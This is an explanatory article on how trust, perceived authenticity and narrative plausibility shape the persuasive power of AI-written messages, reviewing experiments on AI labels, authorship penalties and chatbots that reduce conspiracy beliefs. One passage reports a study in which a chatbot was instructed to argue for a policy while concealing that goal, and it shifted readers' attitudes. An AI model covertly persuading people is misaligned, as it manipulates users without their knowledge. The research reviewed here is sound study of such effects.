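# Trust, perceived authenticity and narrative plausibility as limits on AI-generated persuasion

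## What audiences judge in a persuasive message

AI-generated persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to write or speak messages that change what people believe, how they feel about an issue or what they do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fundraising letter in seconds for next to nothing, and they can also argue in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw no notice about what they were talking to.

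AI-generated messages are cheap to produce, but how well they persuade depends partly on how people judge who is speaking, whether the feeling is real and whether the story could be true. Researchers disagree about how much these judgements limit AI persuasion. Understanding the disagreement requires a few concepts from the psychology of persuasion, several of which have similar names and are easy to confuse.

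### Five judgements about one letter

Suppose a relief charity sends a letter signed by Marta, a flood survivor. She writes that the water came up the stairs at three in the morning, that she and her father sat on the roof until a neighbour reached them by boat, and that the town lost 300 homes. She asks for £20 towards rebuilding.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a source, based on how competent, honest and well-meaning it seems. The source here is the charity as much as Marta. A reader who remembers that the charity's last director went to prison for fraud may believe every word of the letter and still not donate.

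The credibility of a text is how believable the text is. If a charity's letter said that 9,000 homes had been lost in a town where the reader knew only 4,000 people lived, she would reject that claim. She might still trust the charity and assume the number was a typo.

Perceived authenticity is the judgement that a message expresses what its stated sender really thinks or feels. If a charity sends a letter in which Marta describes her fear on a roof during a flood, readers may learn that a copywriter or chatbot wrote it from a two-line case file and that Marta never saw it. The flood happened, the figures are right and the charity is honest, but the description of her fear is not Marta's own. Readers care about this partly because sincere words help them tell a warm person from a cold one, a property that researchers call signal diagnosticity. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated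 Communication* (2025) found that people think they can learn less about a sender's moral character from a message with an AI label.

Narrative plausibility is the judgement that the events of a story fit together and could happen in the real world. If Marta drops her phone in the water and then rings her brother from the roof, readers will notice the contradiction, though they may still believe that there was a flood and that Marta was terrified. Plausibility differs from credibility, since readers can find a novel's plot plausible without taking it for fact, and some true events sound impossible. Research links absorption in a story (narrative transportation) to changes of belief in the story's direction, and an implausible detail can break that absorption.

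The last criterion is emotional resonance, the feeling a message produces in its audience. Marta's letter, rewritten in the style of an insurance claim, could pass every other test and still not move the reader. Conversely, filmgoers cry over characters they know are invented.

Researchers do not always measure these judgements separately. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) distinguishes between the credibility of a source, a medium and a message, and describes a recommended measure of message credibility in which readers rate how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe the content. An AI label that made Marta's letter seem less heartfelt would lower its score on such a scale, even if readers doubted none of the facts.

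### Who is speaking

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on source credibility. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students four short articles on current controversies and varied the name printed at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and that of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, in others. Beforehand, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

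Students judged the same article differently depending on the name it carried. Among those who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when the name was trusted, against 51% when it was distrusted. The names also affected students' own opinions. The share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss described the attitude of a reader faced with a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it", and students did learn the facts equally well from both kinds of source, with about 3.3 correct answers out of four.

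Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the students still remembered much of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. If the same holds for machine authors, an experiment that measures the effect of an AI label a minute after reading may overstate how long the effect lasts. The main analysis included only 61 students, however, and on one of the four topics the distrusted source did slightly better. The study also had no neutral source for comparison, so the results cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name increased a message's influence or *Pravda*'s reduced it.

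Hovland's research distinguished at least two ingredients of source credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. Marta may seem trustworthy about what the night was like but have no expertise on whether the town needs a higher embankment.

### Noticing the attempt

People also react to the persuasion attempt itself. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. In this model, as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems describe it in *The Washing Knowledge Model*, an "agent" makes the attempt and a "target" interprets it using what she knows about the topic, the agent and persuasion in general. Marta's reader may know that the river floods most springs, that this charity spends its money well, and that fundraisers like to open appeals with one named victim. Once she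 spots that technique, she sees the father on the roof as a detail somebody chose.

The usual prediction is that people resist once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is consistent with it. One group saw a prominent label saying that AI had generated the content. Another saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The label alone did not raise people's awareness of the attempt to persuade them, and the chatbot moved them as far as it moved people who saw no label. Seeing the instructions as well raised that awareness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale and cut the shift in attitudes to 6.3 points. Nearly everybody, labelled or not, already knew they were talking to a machine, but they had not known its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured awareness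 after attitudes, so they cannot prove that greater awareness caused the smaller shift.

Resistance is only one possible response. The original model also covers tactics that people trust, and four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed that thinking about persuasion can make a message more credible when the persuader uses a credible tactic. A reader who notices that the charity has enclosed its audited accounts knows why they are there, and may sensibly trust it more. *Priming skepticism*, by the same researchers, suggests that the standard picture is partly an artefact of experiments, which often bring persuasion knowledge to mind with prompts about trickery, so people think only of the sceptical side.

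### What people assume about machines

Readers make further assumptions when the stated author is a machine. One is a mental shortcut that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called the machine heuristic. When people see a cue, such as an AI label, that the source is a machine, they apply what they already believe about machines before weighing the content. They generally expect a machine to be objective and to have no feelings.

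The assumption can work for or against a message. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) distinguishes a positive version, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, that they cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. People who distrust other people tend to hold the positive version. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a questionnaire to measure the shortcut, using three surveys with 1,129 participants, and found that people see machines as expert, efficient and fair but also rigid, superfluous and complex. If so, the same label on Marta's letter should make the count of lost homes more convincing and the account of the night on the roof less convincing.

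The strength of this shortcut is less certain. In an airline-booking experiment with 160 people, *Machine Heuristic* (2019) found users more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a factual tweet from either a journalist or an AI news bot, but the source made no significant difference to how credible, objective or accurate they found it. A difference appeared only among people who believed strongly in the superiority of machines, and only in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. Perhaps AI has become too ordinary a source to trigger the shortcut in most people, though 233 participants are too few to rule out a small effect.

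### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

A researcher can ask readers of Marta's letter how sincere or convincing it was, compare their support for flood relief before and after reading it, or record how much they donate. The first measures their rating of the message or its sender, the second a change in attitude or belief, and the third behaviour. These outcomes don't always change together. For example, a reader may find the letter mawkish and still send £20, or praise it warmly and send nothing. Only a change in belief, attitude or behaviour is persuasion in the strict sense.

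Much of the evidence that AI labels weaken a message consists of ratings. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, showed people a dialogue in which a friend gives Robert a short argument for taking Celunova, a stomach drug. Participants rated how likely Robert was to take it. The average was 55.8 out of 100 when the argument came from "AI" and 71.2 when it came from an average UK citizen. The gap is large, but participants were guessing how a fictional person would react to a fictional drug, and the study did not measure changes in their own views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did measure people's own views and found that a label made practically no difference. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar split: the label made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

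### The real author and the stated author

A text's real author is whoever wrote it, and its stated author is whoever the audience is told wrote it. An AI label is a statement that AI wrote all or part of the text. Suppose a charity tests a letter written and signed by Marta against a chatbot's letter with an AI label, and the chatbot's letter raises less money. The charity can't tell from this test whether the chatbot's writing was worse or the label put people off.

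A message's text and readers' beliefs about who wrote it can have opposite effects on how they judge it. In an experiment by Karinshak and colleagues, cited by Teigen and colleagues, people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages as more persuasive than human-written ones, but rated messages lower when they were labeled as AI-written. Researchers therefore often keep the text the same and assign the label at random, so that any difference between the groups, beyond chance, must come from what people believe about the author. A drop in ratings or influence under an AI label is called the AI-authorship penalty. The penalty does not always appear. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested the same short stories with AI labels, human labels or no labels and found only small, non-significant differences on average.

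A design that changes only the label cannot show whether people also respond differently to what machines and humans actually make, as Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) point out in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They varied both the faces and the labels, pairing real and AI-generated faces with true labels, false labels or none. The brain responses of their 30 viewers changed with the label but did not differ between real and generated faces. The sample is small, and findings about faces may not apply to letters, but this design can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content.

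### How to read the numbers

Many of these experiments use a scale from 0 to 100. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it, before and after an AI argued against it. In the main condition, average confidence fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. Individual results varied, and about one in six of those who began on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side.

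Cohen's *d* puts such shifts on a common footing. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. In the conspiracy study the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, or 20.1 on average, so

*d* = 10.9 / 20.1 = 0.54.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends on the divisor, and dividing by the first standard deviation alone would give 0.70. *d* also does not show what the researchers measured. The gap in the ratings of Robert is roughly 0.64, larger than the change in conspiracy beliefs, but it is a gap in guesses about a fictional man.

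A 95% confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. For the 10.9-point fall, it runs from 8.65 to 13.11. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a simple average, the margin on either side is about 1.96 × SD / √*n*, where SD is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of answers. With a standard deviation of 20, 40 answers give a margin of about 6 points, and 160 give about 3.

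The interval matters most when a study finds no detectable effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. They had decided in advance to treat anything within 3.7 points of zero as practically no effect, and the whole interval falls within that range, which is evidence that the label did little. Costello and colleagues also report several changes to their AI conversations that made no detectable difference, but each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the whole effect, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

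### Three views

Researchers disagree about how persuasive AI can be because they weigh these audience judgements differently. One view is that emotional messages need a human author, because readers discount a feeling that they think nobody had. Another, which Costello and colleagues' results support, is that good evidence persuades people regardless of who supplies it. A third is that a moving story must also be believable, so it will persuade less if its events do not make sense together, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

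## The view that emotional messages need a human author

Suppose a woman reads Marta's letter and sends £20, and a week later the charity's director writes back to say how deeply her kindness moved him. She learns nothing new about the flood from the note, and she already knows what she gave. If the note matters to her, it is because she takes it as a sign that a particular person noticed her gift and felt grateful. That may also be why she gives again next year. Expressions of sympathy and remorse work in a similar way. People send a widow condolence cards to show that they feel for her, since she already knows that her husband has died.

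A thank-you note is evidence of gratitude only if grateful people are more likely to send it than ungrateful people. A chatbot will write the same warm paragraph for a grateful director and an ungrateful one, so a reader who knows that a chatbot wrote the note can't tell from it whether the director is grateful. She can still check factual claims, such as the number of homes lost in the flood, and their accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote them.

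The reader wants to know what the director felt, so better writing doesn't solve this problem, and it doesn't matter whether machines could have feelings. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, describes a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. The worry is older than computers. A character in George Bernard Shaw's play *Candida* jokes about a device that produces love letters, then wonders whether they would mean anything.

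Experiments suggest that the newlywed's reaction is common. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (2025), Claessens, Veitch and Everett asked 3,935 British participants in six studies to judge people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to love letters. Participants often thought less of people who used AI, and much less when the task was personal. They saw people who used it for personal tasks as lazier and less sincere, trustworthy and caring, even when those people had been open about the AI and had good reasons for using it. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people value effort largely because they think someone who makes less effort cares less. Many senders seem to accept the same standard. In New York Institute of Technology's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026), the marketing professor Colleen Kirk and her co-authors explain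 that people often feel guilty when they pass off heartfelt messages written by AI as their own.

### Heartfelt messages from companies

A wedding vow is an extreme case, since few people expect love from a business. Kirk and Givi (2024), in *The AI-Authorship Effect*, tested whether the penalty extends to marketing. They ran seven preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. The experiments covered personal and mass messages, several emotions, and both companies and employees as senders. Science Says' *When AI-written messages backfire*, a newsletter summary of the published article, reports six experiments with more than 2,200 participants. It probably leaves out a supplementary one that Kirk and Givi label WA1.

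In one scenario described in Newswise's *Do Customers Perceive AI-Written Communications as Less Authentic*, participants imagined that a salesman had helped them buy a set of weights and then sent them a heartfelt message saying their purchase had inspired him. Some believed he had written the message himself, and others believed AI had generated it. The AI group was less willing to recommend the store and more likely to switch brands next time, and many in it gave the store poor ratings on a simulated review site.

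Science Says describes an email in which a company told customers who had bought a diet plan that their commitment to losing weight was inspiring. When customers thought AI had written the email, their moral disgust was 58.4% higher and their willingness to recommend the brand was 24.6% lower. It also reports that AI authorship of a sympathetic message after a founder's death doubled disgust and reduced word of mouth by 23.6%.

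The disgust figures may make the effect seem larger than it is. People usually report little disgust at a marketing email, so a small absolute rise makes a large percentage. On a seven-point scale, for instance, a rise from 1.5 to 3 is a doubling, but the average reader is still below the midpoint. The fall of about a quarter in recommendations is more informative, because a recommendation is close to something a company wants customers to do. Kirk and Givi measured behaviour in some cases, but in others they only asked people what they would do in an imagined situation.

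Kirk and Givi explain the loss as a chain in which customers who think AI wrote an emotional message find it less authentic, feel moral disgust (a sense that the sender has done something dishonest or fake), and then become less loyal and speak less well of the company. Their analyses linked disgust to the outcome in all seven experiments, but perceived authenticity was part of the chain in only two. They randomly assigned the stated author, but not perceived authenticity or disgust, so the order of the chain is less certain than the overall penalty.

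Research outside marketing supports the authenticity part of the explanation. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, who rated the same kinds of text lower when they believed AI had written or helped write them. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for this penalty, and several interventions failed to reduce it. However, *Know Your Author* found no clear penalty for its short stories, so the effect on fiction may depend on the texts and the readers.

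### When the penalty shrinks

Kirk and Givi also looked for conditions under which readers would mind less, and found four.

Readers objected less to AI authorship when the message was factual. In an experiment about a sales manager's return to work, AI authorship increased disgust by 64% when the message was emotional and still by 15.9% when it was factual, according to Science Says. The difference fits the argument about gratitude, since a reader who wants to know when the manager will be back does not need anyone to have felt anything.

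The penalty also shrank when AI only edited the text. If the salesman writes that the purchase inspired him and a chatbot corrects his grammar, the sentiment is still his. Readers apparently care more about who came up with the message than about whether AI was used. In practice, a blanket label such as "made with AI" can cover both messages that AI wrote and messages it only edited.

Readers' reactions also depended on who signed the message. Science Says reports that disgust was 140.9% higher when AI wrote a message and a person signed it than when a person did both. People reacted less badly when the AI signed for itself, for example as "The Summit Apparel AI Chatbot". This is a problem for the strongest form of the view, under which a chatbot's signed message of sympathy should do worst because it has no human feeling behind it. The result fits perceived authenticity better, because readers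 who see a chatbot's signature don't mistake the words for an employee's. They may object largely to a person taking credit for feelings he didn't put into words.

Finally, readers penalised AI less when they believed that AI writes most marketing messages. The gap between AI and human messages could have narrowed because readers became more tolerant of AI, or because they stopped giving human writers much credit. Greater tolerance would let a charity use a chatbot safely once everyone else did, whereas less credit for human writers would also reduce the advantage of its handwritten letters.

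A last experiment reversed the penalty. When participants believed that the sender had reused a message originally written by someone else, they reacted worse to a human sender than to an AI. The evidence argument explains only part of this result. Copied words are weak evidence of the copier's feelings, so a person who copies loses the advantage of writing his own message. That explains why participants would react no better to a human than to an AI, but not why they reacted worse.

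Blame probably explains the rest. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) found that consumers see weaker intentions behind an AI agent's offer than behind a human's, and do not suspect the AI of selfishness. If people judge messages the same way, they would see a salesman who copies someone else's heartfelt note as choosing to deceive them, and a chatbot that recycles one as doing what chatbots do. Kirk and Givi did not test this explanation directly. Still, their result suggests that a charity that has sent every donor the same template for ten years may have no human advantage to lose by switching to a chatbot, because its messages are already reused text.

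A human author does not always make a message seem authentic, even when the text is new. In *The illusion of empathy*, people rated a message's authenticity before and after learning its source. The rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the source was AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was a stranger, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. A human author seems to help when readers have some reason to believe in the author's feelings. Marta's charity writes to people it has never met, so they may judge its messages more like a stranger's than a friend's.

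### How much a message tells readers about its sender

Moral disgust is only one explanation of these reactions. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues propose another in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. On their account, readers think a message written with AI tells them less about the sender, whether it makes the sender look good or bad. They don't take the AI use itself as a sign that the sender is cold.

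Signal diagnosticity puts a number on how much a message tells them. For warmth, the score is

*S* = P(message | warm) / [P(message | warm) + P(message | cold)].

P(message | warm) and P(message | cold) are the probabilities that a warm person and a cold person, respectively, would send the message. A score of 0.5 means warm and cold people are equally likely to send it, so the message doesn't help to tell them apart. A score closer to 1 suggests a warm sender, and a score closer to 0 suggests a cold one.

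In their first study, Khadpe and colleagues asked 119 people to imagine that they and a friend called John had helped to plan a neighbourhood fair, which other residents then criticised harshly. John sent a text message that either apologised for his suggestions or blamed the participant's. Half of the participants saw the added line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate like that. The message's score was the warm rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, so ratings of 9 for warm and 3 for cold would give 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75.

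That was in fact the average score for the apology without a label, and with the label it was 0.50. The blaming message scored 0.39 without a label and 0.50 with one. ChatGPT had written all the messages, including those without a label, so its apology worked as a sign of warmth until readers learned where it came from.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what such a change could do to a reader's opinion. If *p* is the probability she gave to the sender's being warm before she read the message, then afterwards it should be

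P(warm | message) = *pS* / [*pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)].

If she starts out 70% sure that John is warm, the apology without a label raises her estimate to 0.7 × 0.75 / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.525 / 0.6, or 87.5%. With the label, her estimate stays at 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%. The blaming message would reduce her estimate to about 60% without a label and leave it at 70% with one.

The calculation is an illustration, since the ratings are not true probabilities. The lowest possible rating was 1, so nobody could say that a cold person would never apologise, and *S* had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9. Khadpe and colleagues also did not ask people how warm they had thought John was beforehand.

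Their second study measured warmth directly. They randomly assigned 280 people to see one of four messages from John, with or without the AI label. Participants then rated him on traits such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly. The average ratings, on a seven-point scale, were as follows.

| Message | No label | AI label | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 | < .001 |
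| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 | < .001 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 | .40 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 | .57 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. The losses for thanks and apologies are large, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.9 for thanks and well over 1 for the apology. People still rated John as warmer when he apologised with AI than when he blamed them with AI, but the difference between the two messages fell by about 70%, from 1.75 points to 0.53.

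### Disgust or a weaker signal

For the messages companies normally send, both explanations predict that AI will spoil a heartfelt thank-you note but do little damage to a delivery notice, which reveals little about the sender's character. They disagree about unpleasant messages. If AI authorship disgusts people, an AI label should make a sender look worse whatever the message says, so a man who uses a chatbot to write a message blaming his friend should look worse than one who writes it himself. If the label only weakens what the message signals about his character, the man who used the chatbot should look less cold.

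Kirk and Givi's experiments can't easily distinguish between these predictions, because marketers seldom brag to customers or blame them in heartfelt language. Khadpe and colleagues' experiments provide at least a partial test. The effect of the label clearly depended on the type of message, and John's ratings for bragging and blaming did not fall. With about 35 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the blame condition runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.7. That rules out a penalty close to the one-point loss for apologies, so disgust can't fully explain the label's effect unless it applies only to warm messages.

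The other half of the diagnosticity claim, that a label makes cold messages look less cold, has much weaker support. Both changes in warmth ratings were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant. In the first study, the blaming message's rise from 0.39 to 0.50 wasn't significant either (*p* = .21). That result is best read as inconclusive, because the test was strict, correcting for comparisons among all four groups, and each group had only 29 or 30 people. If the true effect on warmth is around 0.2 standard deviations, as the bragging result suggests, a study would need nearly 400 people per group to detect it reliably.

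The blaming message was also fairly mild. John said he was upset and worried and that he had trusted the participant's suggestions, and people rated his warmth at about the middle of the scale. A vicious message would be a better test, because this one had little coldness for a label to soften.

Some independent evidence suggests that AI involvement weakens both positive and negative reactions. Garvey and colleagues found that customers responded more favourably to a worse-than-expected offer when an AI made it, and to a better-than-expected offer when a human did. They attribute both results to people seeing weaker intentions behind an AI, which would make a bad offer seem less greedy and a good one less kind. An AI agent making an offer is not the same as a friend using ChatGPT, but the pattern matches what Khadpe and colleagues predicted.

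Disgust and weaker signals may also act together. Both would lower John's rating for an apology, which would help explain why that loss is so large. For blame, they would have opposite effects that might roughly cancel out, leaving the small, non-significant changes the study found. A combination would also account for Kirk and Givi's reversal, since weak evidence alone can't explain why a person who copies does worse than a machine.

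Participants' explanations for John's use of AI fit the weaker-signal account better. Khadpe and colleagues asked those who had seen the label why they thought he had used it, and assigned 145 tags to the answers. Of these, 73 were for needing help finding the words, 30 for the sensitive topic, 22 for a lack of time and 11 for laziness. Only 9 were for not caring about the other person. However, the question asked for John's reasons, so people who felt some disgust might not have mentioned it.

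People who saw the label rated John as less competent (4.09, against 4.70 among those who did not see it), with no clear difference between types of message. He seemed well-meaning but unable to write his own text messages. For a charity, seeming less competent might be tolerable in a thank-you note but bad in a report on how it spent its money.

The messages in these experiments were imaginary, as was the friend who sent them, and the participants were in the United States. The experiments did not test whether people would forgive a real friend or help him with the next fair.

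### Why effort matters

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people treat unassisted words as an honest signal, one that reliably shows an underlying trait because it is hard to fake. The usual theory behind this is costly signalling, which biologists and economists developed independently and which starts from a conflict of interest. Someone who has wronged you may be truly sorry, or may want forgiveness so that he can do it again, and only he knows which. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* explains that an apology can separate the two if it requires a sacrifice greater than what the cheat would gain from it. Saying "I'm sorry" requires too little sacrifice to do this.

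The same sacrifice can deter a cheat but not a sincere person because they expect different benefits. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Some players stop cooperating after a betrayal but start again if the other player apologizes.

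Suppose 20 rounds remain after a betrayal. A sincere apologiser returns to mutual cooperation and gets 2 points a round instead of 1, so the apology is worth up to 20 points to him. A faker betrays his partner again in the next round, gets 3 points instead of 1, and then has to apologise again, so each apology is worth only 2 points to him. If apologising takes between 2 and 20 points from a player, it will therefore deter the faker and still be worthwhile for the sincere player. Rosenstock and O'Connor's full model also includes accidents and fakers who fail to convince. They found that guilty apology evolves most easily when guilt is hard to fake, the players meet many times and apologising doesn't take too many points from them.

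People do seem to find an apology more sincere when it takes money or effort. Earlier experiments by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, which Lev-Ari (2025) reviews in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, found this effect when the offender had paid to send the apology or had gone to an early class he wasn't enrolled in to deliver it. Lev-Ari's own studies suggest that word length matters too. In 50 apologies from social media, people used words about one letter longer than in their other posts. When 49 British readers ranked apologies with nearly the same meaning, they tended to judge those with longer words more apologetic.

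This last cue shows the difficulty that chatbots create. "I did not mean to respond in a confrontational manner" takes a person slightly more effort to write than a plainer version, but the difference is negligible for a chatbot. Lev-Ari used ChatGPT to produce the alternative wordings. A long, considerate apology used to suggest that somebody had spent time on it. Now it may take ten seconds, whether or not the sender is sincere.

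However, a signal stays honest if senders who exaggerate would lose more than they gain, even if honest senders give up nothing. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows this mathematically, and shows that an honest signal can even benefit its sender. Its models come from animal communication, but the point carries over to the charity's director. If he is grateful, he may find the thank-you note easy and even pleasant to write. The note is still evidence of his gratitude, because an indifferent director would find it a chore and probably skip it. A chatbot removes that chore, which makes the note weaker evidence. The trade-off explanation also fits Khadpe and colleagues' suggestion that warm people express warmth more easily, and it means that an awkward two-line note could be better evidence of gratitude than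 a laboured page.

Some field evidence suggests that a written signal weakens in this way when writing takes little effort, although the evidence comes from hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Before the tool arrived, workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to get a reply from the employer. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%.

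The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Workers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it, presumably because employers could no longer distinguish those letters from the automatic ones. This lends some support to the more pessimistic reading of Kirk and Givi's fourth condition, in which human authors may lose their advantage when readers assume that AI writes most messages. The comparison is limited because a cover letter shows skill and interest more than warmth, and because GPT-4 had come out only a month before the tool.

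Employers on the site began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the platform and which a chatbot could not write for the applicant. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers with no record. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, at least in the first few months.

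## The view that evidence persuades whoever supplies it

Employers who could no longer learn much from cover letters turned to reputation scores. Similarly, readers of a factual argument can check its evidence instead of relying on its author. Suppose Marta's charity writes that the river has flooded five times since 1990 and that a higher embankment would have held it back each time. A reader can look up the floods and compare their heights with that of the planned embankment. The list of floods would support the embankment equally well if it had been compiled by a chatbot or by a copywriter who had never seen the river.

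On this view, AI persuades mainly by supplying relevant facts and arguments, so doubts about its sincerity matter little. People who hold this view can accept that a machine-written wedding vow is worthless, because they see changing someone's mind about what is true as a different task.

The main evidence concerns belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought facts could do little to change, because believers want the theory to be true or treat counterevidence as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced such beliefs considerably (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15) and that the reduction lasted at least two months. It was unclear whether the facts caused the reduction, because participants had also talked to a patient, polite machine that the researchers had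 described as neutral.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (2026) investigates the reason by varying the conversation. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants. GPT-4 summarised each person's conspiracy belief in a sentence, and the person rated that sentence before and after three rounds of chat. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the baseline conversation or to one of seven variations.

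| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had to describe the evidence, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected to debate the AI | 11.9 |
| Announced aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
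| General summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated the belief before listing their evidence | 10.3 |

Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the baseline. In that version, 5.7% of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side, against 16.5% in the baseline group. Even the 3.8-point fall in ratings may overstate its effect. In the second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Subtracting that drift leaves about 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them, so removing the facts eliminated roughly three-quarters of the effect. The comparison is rough because the control group comes from a different experiment.

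The last two rows of the table show that belief fell just as far whether or not the rated sentence included the participant's evidence. This suggests that a lower rating did not mean only that the participant had given up one detail.

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the AI needed a conversation at all. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. Taking off the control group's 1.4 points, the single message kept

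(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) = 0.79,

or about 79% of the effect. The 95% interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the conversation may have added a good deal or nothing.

Political experiments disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found conversations 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another, so the message had about 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. All three results are encouraging for charities that send letters, which can't respond to the reader.

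The experiments are weaker evidence that a factor doesn't matter, because the first could easily have missed a moderate difference. For example, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5 when participants knew the AI's aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a loss of 6.3 points when they showed people their chatbot's instructions, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

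The warnings also differed. Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, but described it as "neutral and non-judgmental". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read that their chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal. People may tolerate an open attempt to persuade them much better than a hidden one.

The version without facts also doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because its instructions ruled out evidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and reasoning in general, which removed sources, precision and logic together. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain the result, since the short replies worked at least as well as the baseline with about a third fewer factual claims (17.7 per conversation against 26.2). Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on finding the right counterevidence for a particular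 believer.

### Stories and appeals to feeling

Without facts, the AI relied on emotional appeals. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11 and the first responders. It also used more stories and analogies than in the baseline, and built about as much rapport.

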